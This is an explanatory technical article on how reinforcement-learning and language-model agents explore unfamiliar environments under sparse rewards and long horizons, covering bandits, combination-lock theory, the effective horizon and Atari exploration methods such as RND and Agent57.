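# How AI agents explore and adapt to unfamiliar environments, and why sparse rewards and long horizons make it hard

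## What exploration, adaptation, sparse reward and horizon mean

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and receives the results over many steps. In an unfamiliar environment, nobody has told the agent what its actions do, what counts as success or how to achieve it, so it has to find out by acting. Researchers study this problem mostly in games and simulated worlds, because they can count every action there and restart whenever they want.

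*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case of this. Forty people each played a small platform game without a manual. They did not know which figure on the screen was theirs, and the only feedback was a single signal when they finished. On average they took just under a minute, or about 3,000 inputs. A learning program designed for scarce feedback, but with no initial knowledge of ladders or fire, needed about 4 million inputs to finish the same game. Standard methods were too slow to finish it. The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark covered in its own section later, similarly have a few buttons, no instructions, and levels that end when the player meets an unstated condition.

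### The basic terms

The *state* of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. In a platform game, this includes where each figure stands and whether the player holds the key. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as the picture on the screen. Textbooks often treat the two as the same, which simplifies the mathematics, but an agent searching a company's files sees one folder at a time and has to remember the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore gives the agent an internal state, which the agent updates after each action and observation. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from that internal state. The agent's memory may be a recurrent network, which feeds its own earlier results back in, or, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a running estimate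 of what the environment's hidden state is likely to be.

An *action* is one choice, such as a key press or a line typed into a terminal. An *episode* runs from a starting position to an ending, after which the environment resets. A *rollout* is the record of one attempt, from first action to last. After every action the environment returns a *reward*, which is a number. In the platform game, the reward is zero at every step except the one that reaches the goal. Researchers call a reward that is zero almost everywhere *sparse*.

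The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with the distant ones scaled down:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and takes 3,000 steps. At the start, that reward is worth about 0.05 if γ = 0.999, but less than a trillionth if γ = 0.99, which leaves the agent with practically no reason to head for the goal.

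The *horizon* is the number of steps the agent must take before the outcome is final. It is one for a pull on a slot machine and hundreds or thousands for a platform game.

### Exploring and exploiting

A player faces a slot machine with two arms. The left arm pays one coin half the time and the right arm pays one coin 60% of the time, but the player knows neither figure. The player can *exploit* by pulling the arm with the better record so far, or *explore* by pulling the other arm to learn more about it. Each pull can do only one of these, so exploring more leaves fewer pulls for exploiting.

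Suppose a player tries each arm once and from then on always exploits. One time in five (0.5 × 0.4), the left arm pays on its first try and the right arm does not. The left arm's average then stays above zero however badly it does later, while the right arm's average stays at zero, so the player never pulls the better arm again. Over 1,000 pulls, this mistake costs her about 100 coins. A player who instead picks an arm at random on one pull in ten will eventually discover the error, and after that the random pulls cost her only about 5 coins per 1,000 pulls.

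Finding the better arm takes many pulls because the arms differ so little. Each needs about 200 pulls before the gap reaches two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for telling a real difference from luck. Exploring is worthwhile only if enough pulls remain to use what it reveals, so the player should exploit if she has one pull left but explore for a good while first if she has a million.

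In games, unlike with the slot machine, the informative action may come only after a long sequence of other actions, so one random key press explores almost nothing. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a set of small test tasks, includes one that tests this kind of search, which researchers call deep exploration. The next section shows how quickly the amount of searching required can grow.

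### Rare reward, late reward and new environments

People use "sparse reward" to describe several different problems that need different solutions. Reward can be rare, meaning that few actions or sequences of actions earn any. It can be delayed, arriving long after the actions that earned it. The environment can also be new, with rules unlike those the agent has encountered before, which makes the task harder even when reward is plentiful.

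Opening a four-digit lock without knowing the code is hard only because reward is rare. One code in 10,000 opens it, but the owner knows how locks work and sees the result of each attempt at once, so it is clear which attempt earned the reward. The owner only has to search, which takes about 5,000 tries on average.

A small test task called *umbrella* isolates the problem of late reward. The agent sees whether it will need an umbrella and decides whether to take one. According to *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021), it then passes through a chain of unrelated states, surrounded by random, meaningless features, and collects its reward in the final state. A random choice is right half the time, so reward is common, and the agent can practise on the same task without limit. The difficulty is *credit assignment*, which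 means finding out which of many actions deserves credit or blame for a later outcome. This is harder when actions depend on each other. In an example from *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), picking up a key is useless unless the agent then opens the door.

An environment can be unfamiliar even when feedback is constant and immediate. For example, a player steers a dot towards a target, and the score changes with every movement. But the arrow keys have been rewired, so everything the player knew about them is wrong. Unfamiliarity alone can be enough to trouble strong models. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) let language models test cases at will and immediately see the reward every available action would have earned. The rules also changed midway without notice, and none of the eight models got 70% of the way from random choice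 to perfect play.

Whether an environment is new depends on the agent's history. The learning program in the platform game had 4 million inputs to get used to it, so by the end the game was no longer new to the program. To test an agent on something it cannot have practised, researchers use a *held-out environment*, which they keep from the model and its developers until the test.

Theorists have mostly treated rare and late reward together, so it has been unclear which does more harm. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates them in a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent chooses a series of velocities, one per time step, which add up to an end point. Reward is rare because it is high only if the end point falls close to a target, and late because it depends mostly on the sum of the moves. When the agent's average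 aim is off by a distance d, the relative speed of learning falls as e^(−d²/2). The unit of d is the effective width of the target, which grows with the target's real size and with the random variation in the agent's actions, so an agent that explores more has an effectively bigger target. An agent that starts six widths off initially learns about nine million times more slowly than one that starts two widths off. Adding time steps did not delay when the agent learned to hit the target, and only added a later phase in which the agent straightened its path.

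The result on late reward will probably hold less cleanly in practice. The equations describe the average update and leave out the noise of real training. Late reward usually hurts learning through that noise, because a single number at the end is used to judge every action before it. The agent in the model also commits to all its moves before it sees any result. The paper makes a good case that rare reward can stop learning from getting started, but a much weaker one that late reward is harmless.

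### Two kinds of agent and two ways to adapt

The classic *reinforcement-learning agent* begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and no prior knowledge. It adapts by training. After each batch of rollouts, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions from high-return rollouts more likely. If every rollout in the batch returned zero, the algorithm has no higher-return rollouts to reinforce.

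A *language-model agent* runs a large language model, a network that has already learned from an enormous body of text (its *pretraining*), in a loop. The model reads the latest observation, writes an action, and reads the result. The model only turns input into output, and the software that does the rest is called the *harness*. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as controlling, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it stores its state and when the run stops. An agent's test score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. On one game in *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built, while on another game it scored 0% either way.

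Developers can also train language models by reinforcement learning, as a later section explains. But a language-model agent often enters a new environment with its weights fixed, and only the text it works from changes. This text includes the history of its attempts, its notes and its saved files. Together, these may form a *world model*, an account of how the environment responds to actions.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of adaptation can do. They wrote twenty text games with hidden rules and had agents play each for five or ten episodes, without changing the agents' weights. When the harness discarded each episode before the next began, Kimi K3's score rose by 0.3 points, on a normalised scale, between its first few episodes and its last few. When the harness instead put the full record of earlier episodes into the prompt, the score rose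 by 16.9 points. Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1 points without the record and gained 11.4 with it. Because the weights were the same in both conditions, whatever the agents had learned was in the prompt.

Training usually takes many rollouts, and its effects last. Saved text can help after a single episode, but only until the harness clears it. Space is also limited, so the full-record method drops its oldest episodes once the history outgrows the model's context, the amount of text it can read at once. The two approaches can overlap, since some systems fine-tune their weights during the test.

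### How prior knowledge helps and misleads

Dubey and colleagues tested how much of the human advantage came from prior knowledge. They built a larger platform game, with a key, a door, ladders, spikes and an enemy, and had 120 people play each version of it. The game took 1.8 minutes on average with ordinary pictures, 4.3 when the objects and ladders were redrawn as plain blocks of colour, and 6.1 when the meanings were reversed, so that the deadly spikes looked like ice cream and the ladders looked like fire. Knowledge also changed what people tried first. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the ordinary version, but only 42 of 120 did so when the key and door were coloured blocks.

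Simple arithmetic helps explain that order. Suppose one of 1,000 possible plans works. A player who tries them in random order needs about 500 attempts on average. A player whose knowledge puts the right plan among the first five needs at most five. If that knowledge puts the right plan last, the player needs all 1,000 attempts, about twice as many as a player who knows nothing, and a player who has ruled the plan out will never find it.

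Language models bring a lot of knowledge to a game and run the same risk. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reviewed 160 replays and found that the two models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, then wasted actions on the wrong game's controls. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen steeply since. *EvoBelief* (2026) offers a more controlled case. Its baseline agent relied on its pretrained expectations and was competent where the environment mostly matched them. It almost never succeeded in two families of tasks that each required one step it did not expect and allowed 24 steps to find it by chance.

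To get out of this trap, an agent has to take actions that look wrong. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) states that exploration sometimes requires atypical or counterintuitive actions, which lie outside the behaviour the model is most confident in. A policy that favours its most confident choices will seldom try them.

Prior knowledge also makes learning harder to measure. An agent that does well in a supposedly new game may have worked out the rules or may already have known them, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) warns that improvement due to priors can be mistaken for learning. Li and colleagues designed their games with this in mind. In one of them, working hard doesn't help the player's career, and the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch.

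## Why search grows exponentially with the horizon

An agent with no useful prior knowledge has to search, and the search time depends mostly on the horizon and on what the agent learns from a failed attempt. The standard illustration is the *combination lock*, a toy environment that *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons in 1993. The agent presses H buttons in sequence, choosing among A buttons each time. Only one sequence opens the lock and earns a reward of 1, and all others earn nothing.

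An agent that presses one of A buttons at random gets each step right with probability 1/A, so it gets all H steps right with probability 1/A^H. With four buttons and ten steps, that is 1 in 1,048,576. Doubling the buttons to eight makes it about 1 in a billion, but doubling the steps to twenty instead makes it about 1 in a trillion.

### What a dead end is worth

Suppose a wrong press turns on a red light that stays on for the rest of the attempt. The agent can now solve the lock one step at a time. It tries buttons at the first step until one leaves the light off, then starts every later attempt with that button and moves on to the second step. Each step takes at most three failures, because if three buttons are wrong the fourth must be right. Ten steps produce at most 30 failures, plus the attempt that opens the lock, for a maximum of H(A − 1) + 1 = 31 attempts. The average is 16. An eleventh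 step would add at most three attempts, whereas with random pressing it would multiply the average number of attempts by four.

Without the light, every attempt looks the same until the last press, and each failure rules out only one of about a million sequences. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that in the worst case any algorithm has to try about half of all the sequences to have an even chance of finding the right one. For this lock, that is about 524,000 attempts.

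An agent that sees the light can still fail to use it. *Q-learning*, a classic algorithm, estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. It usually explores by the *ε-greedy* rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one instead. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent happens to open the lock, because a dead end gives the same reward as a correct step. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that opening a lock with two buttons this way takes on the order of 2^H attempts, even though the lock has only H + 2 states. The same rule is also slow on a slot machine, but not exponentially slow.

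Misleading rewards make exploration harder. In a lock that *PC-PG* (2020) uses as a test, each correct step gives a reward of −1/H and a dead end gives zero, so an agent that follows the immediate reward learns to head for the dead ends. Starting with easier versions of the task can help a lot. *TorsionNet* (2020) considers an agent that practises on a lock with one step, then two, then three, keeping what it has learned. Random exploration then needs a number of samples that grows roughly with the cube of the final length, whereas starting on the full lock needs a number that doubles with each added step. This approach requires someone to supply the shorter locks, each with its own reward.

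### Optimism under uncertainty

Systematic search on the lock is a special case of the principle that an agent should assume anything poorly known is as good as it could plausibly be. An agent that acts on this assumption either gains reward or finds out that its estimate was too high and lowers it.

For a slot machine with several arms, the best-known version is the *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the bonus that it adds to each arm's average. At pull number t, the player chooses the arm with the highest value of

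average payout of the arm + √(2 ln t / N)

where N is the number of times she has pulled that arm. The bonus is large enough that the chance of the arm's true average lying above the total is at most 1/t⁴.

The machine from the previous section has a left arm that pays half the time and a right arm that pays 60% of the time. After 100 pulls, the player has tried the left arm 90 times, with an average of 0.50, and the right arm 10 times, with an unlucky average of 0.40. The left arm scores 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82 and the right arm scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36, so she pulls the right arm. If the right arm kept averaging 0.40, she would return to the left arm after about 44 more pulls.

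The usual measure of such a strategy is its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always making the best choice. If a player pulls at random one time in ten, her regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls. UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of that number. On this machine, UCB loses more at first because it tests the left arm so thoroughly, but over a million pulls it loses roughly 250 coins, while she loses about 5,000.

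In an environment with many steps, the agent applies the same optimism to whole plans. It starts by assuming that every untried action leads to the full reward of 1. If a press at the first step of the lock turns on the light, the agent lowers its estimate for that press to zero. If the light stays off, the agent reaches a new state where every action is untried, so it still values both that state and the press that led there at 1. The agent therefore keeps returning to the furthest point it has reached and trying something new from there, which is the search that takes at most 31 attempts.

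*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that optimistic planning avoids exponential growth. When an optimistic plan earns less than the agent predicted, the shortfall is at most the sum of the errors in its estimates at the steps it took. The errors therefore add up over the horizon rather than multiply, and they occur at steps where the agent has just collected data. If the estimates are not optimistic, small errors can make the policy exponentially worse.

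### Posterior sampling

*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, replaces the bonus with a random draw. The agent assigns a probability to each possible model of the environment, draws one according to those probabilities, acts as if it were correct, and updates the probabilities with what it observes.

In the previous section, a player who pulled each arm once could get stuck if the left arm paid and the right one did not. Suppose she started out considering every payout rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for each arm. If she draws a rate for each arm from her beliefs after those two pulls, the right arm's rate will be higher one time in six, so she will soon try it again. As evidence builds up, the worse arm rarely gets the higher draw.

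On the lock, each draw is a complete sequence that fits everything the agent has seen so far. The agent follows it until the light comes on, rules out the button that caused it, and draws again. This also takes 16 attempts on average and never more than 31. It works because the agent sticks to one guess for the whole attempt. An agent that adds randomness at every step keeps straying from the part of the sequence it has already solved.

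### What the theory guarantees

Most guarantees cover *tabular* environments, which have a finite number S of states that the agent can tell apart and list in a table. The rules must also stay the same from one episode to the next. Theorists then bound either the regret over K episodes or the *sample complexity*, the number of episodes an agent needs to find a policy within some margin ε of the best one. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in ε-greedy.)

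Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound of S × A × H actions for R-MAX, an optimistic algorithm, in environments without randomness. The ten-step lock with a light has 12 states, so the bound is 480 actions, or 48 attempts of ten presses, which is not far above the 31 it actually takes. Random environments need many more episodes because the agent has to try each action repeatedly to estimate its effects.

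### Whether a long horizon is costly in itself

The lock gets harder with every added step, yet by 2018 the best guarantees hardly depended on the horizon H. In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal suggested that the assumptions behind these guarantees might have hidden the difficulty. Most analyses capped the reward at each step at 1/H, which excludes a lock that gives its whole reward at the last press. A fairer assumption caps only the total reward for the episode, at 1. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020), Zhang, Ji and Du describe the resulting conjecture that, under this assumption, the number of episodes must grow in proportion to H.

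The conjecture was false. Ruosong Wang and colleagues refuted it in 2020 with a method whose number of episodes grows only with a power of the logarithm of H, although its computing time is exponential. Zhang and colleagues then designed an efficient algorithm, based on UCB, with a regret of about

√(SAK) + S²A

times logarithmic factors, which include log H. Even a problem with a single step per episode has a regret of at least about √(SAK), so once K is large, planning far ahead costs almost nothing extra.

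The result assumes that the environment follows the same rules at every step, so a long episode in a small environment revisits the same states and yields more data about them. If the rules can change from step to step, regret must in general grow with √H. The bounds are also stated in episodes, and a longer episode still takes more actions.

Later work removed the logarithm too, but with bounds that grow much faster with the number of states. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) proves a bound on the number of episodes that is exponential in the number of states. The newest result, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a regret of about √(SAK) + S⁸A³. For the 12-state lock, S⁸A³ is about 27.5 billion. An agent cannot lose more than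 1 per episode, so this bound is uninformative until the agent has played roughly that many episodes. The matching term in Zhang and colleagues' bound, S²A, is 576. Removing the logarithm settles a theoretical question, but the logarithm of a million is only about 14, so the older bound is far more useful in a small environment like this one.

These bounds still grow with S, so they don't help much in large environments. In the lock, S grows along with H, since every step has its own state. Without the light, the agent can tell situations apart only by the presses that led to them, which makes about 1.4 million states for ten steps, so S itself grows exponentially with H. Screens have far more states. A 64-by-64 grid of black and white squares can show 2^4096 different pictures, and an agent will never see most of them once, let alone often enough to fill in a table. According to *Towards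 More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025), most work on removing the horizon from such bounds covers tabular environments or ones with a simple linear structure.

### Why random exploration often works anyway

In practice, many reinforcement-learning agents explore more or less at random and still learn to play video games over long horizons. To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues took 155 environments from popular benchmarks, including shortened Atari games, and removed the randomness. They then listed every state in each environment, tens of millions in some cases, which let them calculate the best policy exactly.

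They also calculated how well an agent does if it takes one chosen action and then plays at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action that scores best by this measure is optimal. PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, found an optimal policy within five million actions in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The paper turns this observation into an algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions m times, playing randomly after each sequence. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. GORP takes H² × A^k × m actions in total, or H² × A^h, where h = k + log_A(m). The smallest h that gives GORP an even chance of finding the optimal policy is the *effective horizon*.

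When the four-button lock gives a reward only at the end, random play after the right first press opens it once in 262,144 tries, so GORP needs hundreds of thousands of rollouts to detect that the press was right. The effective horizon is about 10, the same as the real one. If the lock instead gives one point for every correct press until the first mistake, the right first press scores 1.33 points on average and a wrong one scores nothing. A few rollouts are then enough, and the effective horizon is close to 1. Giving the same points in one sum at the end would not change this, because GORP uses only the total. This fits Vastola and Rajan's finding that rare reward does more harm than late reward.

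For example, in the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions available at each step, a search could take about 10²⁵ actions in the worst case, but the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) both solved it in under 1.5 million actions.

The table shows how well different formulas predict the number of actions PPO needed, across the environments it solved. The last row uses DQN's results as the prediction.

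| Prediction | Rank correlation with PPO | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, H × A^H / 2 | 0.24 | 72 billion-fold |
| Optimistic exploration, S × A × H | 0.26 | 20-fold |
| Effective horizon, H² × A^h | 0.81 | 31-fold |
| DQN's actual number | 0.77 | 2.3-fold |

The effective horizon ranks environments by difficulty about as well as a second learning algorithm does. In 86% of cases, it also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes". It was less accurate at predicting the speedup from adding rewards along the way, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

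The idea carries over to environments with some randomness. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave every action in the same 155 environments a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous action. GORP mostly failed there because it memorises a fixed list of actions. A version that trains a neural network on the random rollouts solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, and it never succeeded where both of them failed.

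The effective horizon is better at explaining results than at forecasting them. Calculating it exactly requires a complete table of the environment, which would make exploration unnecessary. It also doesn't account for generalisation, where an agent applies what it learned in some states to similar ones. In addition, the environments were established benchmarks, and researchers may tend to keep games on which their algorithms make some progress, so random play could be less informative in other environments.

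### How good the hints have to be

If intermediate information makes long searches feasible, its accuracy matters. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) studies this for language models that search for a good answer while writing it. At each step the model has several possible continuations, and a second network, the reward model, scores the unfinished answer. The hard case in the proof is a combination lock, a random hidden sequence that covers two thirds of the steps.

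Let ε now stand for the reward model's error, roughly the proportion by which its score for an unfinished answer can differ from its scores one step later. In the worst case, the search time grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For an answer of 300 steps, this factor is about 190 million with an error of 10% and about 7 with an error of 1%.

Feedback on every step can matter even when the horizon is very short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents that see a reward after each step with agents that see only the total. Learning from only the total requires little extra data if some fixed mix of situations covers everything that any policy could reach. Without such a mix, it can require exponentially more data. The paper constructs a family of two-step problems where this happens even though the agent knows in advance what every action does.

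## Exploration methods for agents that start from nothing

Optimistic exploration needs a count of visits to every state, but a game screen has too many possible states for that. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers tested several substitutes for these counts on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Agents without human demonstrations passed the average human player in 2018 and the human world record by 2020. The methods are still worth knowing because each fails in a different way.

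### Why early agents scored nothing

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of traps. The first reward comes from picking up a key, which is visible in the first room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. A long fall or touching the skull costs a life, and nothing on the way earns any points.

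Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). The original DQN trained on 200 million frames, which is 50 million actions at four frames each, so purely random play would have reached the key about 100 times. But DQN soon stops playing at random and, like the Q-learning agent at the combination lock, mostly follows estimates that are all close to zero. A reward this rare barely changes them. Most agents published by 2016 scored close to zero.

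Poor exploration was only part of the problem. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained PPO on the game for 1.97 billion frames without an exploration bonus, and it averaged 2,497 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human. A newer algorithm with ten times the data therefore reached about half the human score without any new exploration method, so PPO's score is a fairer baseline than zero for the methods below.

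### Counting visits

The simplest exploration bonus pays the agent for going where it has rarely been:

bonus = β / √N

Here N is the number of times the agent has visited the state, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the fourth visit is half as large as for the first, and the bonus for the hundredth is a tenth as large. UCB's bonus shrinks with N in the same way. The agent adds this bonus to the game's reward and learns from the sum. Researchers call such a bonus an *intrinsic reward*.

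With so many possible screens, N is nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced N with a *pseudo-count*, which also credits a screen with visits to similar ones. Their agent trains a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is, given all the screens so far. When a new screen arrives, the model gives its probability ρ, trains on the screen once, and then gives the updated probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

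N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The formula treats the model's probabilities as if they came from counting. If the screen had appeared N̂ times in n̂ observations, its probability would be N̂/n̂ before the update and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1) after it. Solving these two equations gives N̂. If the probability rises from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the screen is nearly new. If it rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99.

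The agent receives a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the number of pseudo-visits to a screen. The bonus is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.005 after 100 pseudo-visits. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to travel consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half as many frames as DQN had used.

The method depends heavily on the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. A model that keeps updating strongly on every screen makes familiar places look new. In a test on the game Freeway, the pseudo-counts were far below the real number of visits, though they were still higher for a common event than for a rare one.

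### Curiosity and the noisy television

Another approach rewards the agent for surprise. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next, and its bonus is the size of the prediction error. As a place becomes familiar, the agent predicts it better and the bonus there disappears, so the agent moves on.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails if part of the environment is random. Suppose one room contains a television showing static. Nobody can predict the next picture, so the error never shrinks, and the agent can collect a high bonus forever by standing in front of the screen. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*.

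Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to solve it by ignoring whatever the agent cannot influence. Their method trains two models together. The inverse model receives two consecutive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this, it converts each screen into a list of numbers, φ, which has no reason to include things like leaves moving in the wind, because they don't help with the guess. The forward model receives φ and the chosen action and predicts the next φ. The bonus is

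(η/2) × ‖predicted φ − actual φ‖²

where η is a scaling factor and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists.

This was tested in a nine-room maze built from the game Doom, with a single reward at the goal. When the goal was 270 steps away, the standard agent never learned to reach it, while the curious agent succeeded in every run. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs. With 40% of the picture replaced by static, the curious agent still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

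Another agent, trained on Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity, got through more than 30% of the first level and then stopped at a pit that takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent never saw the other side, so it received no curiosity bonus for getting closer to crossing.

The inverse model also has a weakness. If the agent holds the remote control, its actions change the picture, so the television counts as something it can influence. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a maze, and it slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training.

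A similar problem occurred in Montezuma's Revenge without any television. The standard test uses *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so that agents cannot succeed by memorising a fixed sequence. Burda and colleagues found that an agent with a prediction-error bonus stepped back and forth between two rooms. It could not predict whether a sticky action would carry it through the doorway, so it kept earning a bonus there. It averaged 400 points, far less than PPO without a bonus. This agent predicted random features of the screen instead of using an inverse model, so the result doesn't directly test Pathak and colleagues' design. But an inverse model would probably not have removed the problem, because the agent's own actions decide which room it is in.

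### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' own method, *random network distillation* (RND), asks a prediction question whose answer involves no chance:

1. Create a target network f with random weights and never train it. It converts each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers, but always the same list for the same screen.
2. Train a second network, the predictor f̂, to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent sees.
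3. Give the agent a bonus equal to the predictor's error, scaled to keep its typical size steady:

bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor is accurate on screens similar to those it has trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error is a rough measure of novelty. The doorway no longer causes trouble because both rooms soon become familiar and the agent doesn't have to predict which one comes next.

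The agent also keeps separate estimates of future game reward and future bonus. The game reward stops at "game over", but the bonus carries on into the next attempt. If the bonus stopped there too, the agent would lose all its future bonuses by dying, and it would learn to avoid risky jumps that might lead somewhere new.

With sticky actions, RND averaged 8,152 points after 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play. It was the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One run still found 21 rooms when the agent received only the bonus, without the game score. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once.

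RND doesn't handle choices whose rewards come much later. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last two doors block the way out, so the player has to save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening those would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving a key is rarely large enough to make up for those points. Once the agent has collected all the rewards it can reliably get, it also keeps jumping over skulls and dodging laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to survive and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

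Contrary to what Burda and colleagues argued, RND only partly avoids the noisy-television problem. It can cope with a television that switches randomly between familiar pictures, because the target network's output for each picture is fixed and the predictor can learn it. But endless static keeps producing pictures that the predictor has never trained on. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that in a 3D maze with a television showing static, RND gave its highest bonuses for watching the television.

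How much this distraction matters depends on the task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared RND with an agent that trains to reach a specified goal. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, even after it had found the goal. Yet the television lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

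### Making old places worth revisiting

Another weakness of both counts and RND is that their bonuses fade permanently. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors. It explores half of the left one, then switches to the right one. By the time it finishes the right one, the first half of the left corridor no longer gives a bonus, and the agent may have forgotten how to walk through it. The unexplored half would still give a bonus, but nothing leads the agent back to it. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this *detachment*.

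*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) keeps the novelty bonus from vanishing as states become familiar over training. It multiplies two measures of novelty. The first compares the current state with a memory of the current episode and gives a bonus of about 1/√n, where n is a soft count of similar states in that memory. The memory is emptied at the start of every episode, so a room the agent has seen thousands of times earns a bonus again in the next episode. The second is RND's error, converted into a multiplier between 1 and 5, so a state that is new over the agent's whole life can earn up to five times as much as a familiar one. To ignore irrelevant changes, the method compares states using features from an inverse model like Pathak and colleagues'.

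An exploration bonus that never fades would permanently distort how the agent plays. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in one network, each weighting the bonus differently, from zero to 0.3. The policies with a positive weight find new places, while the policy with zero weight learns to score points.

In mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step, an RND agent learned not to walk into walls, which would have ended the episode, but it did not explore, since even stepping back and forth produced new images. An agent given only the new exploration bonus explored each branch to its end before backtracking.

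On Montezuma's Revenge, Never Give Up averaged about 10,400 points after 35 billion frames, the same as its base agent with a plain RND bonus. But on Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards, it averaged 8,400 points, while earlier methods without demonstrations or special access had scored nothing. It crossed 14 rooms in that game before receiving its first reward.

The right amount of exploration varies from game to game and changes during training. Before each episode, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) uses a bandit algorithm, a version of upper confidence bound (UCB), to pick one of 32 policies based on game scores from recent episodes. Each policy has its own exploration bonus weight and discount rate γ. *Agent57* also splits the network in two, with one part for game reward and one for the bonus, because a large bonus had been drowning out the game reward.

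Agent57 was the first agent to beat the average human on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It did so on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, for the last one, Skiing. Skiing is hard mainly because the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end, and Agent57 needed a very high discount factor to learn it. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 9,352 points, so its added components made it more general but did not make it better at this game.

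### Returning before exploring

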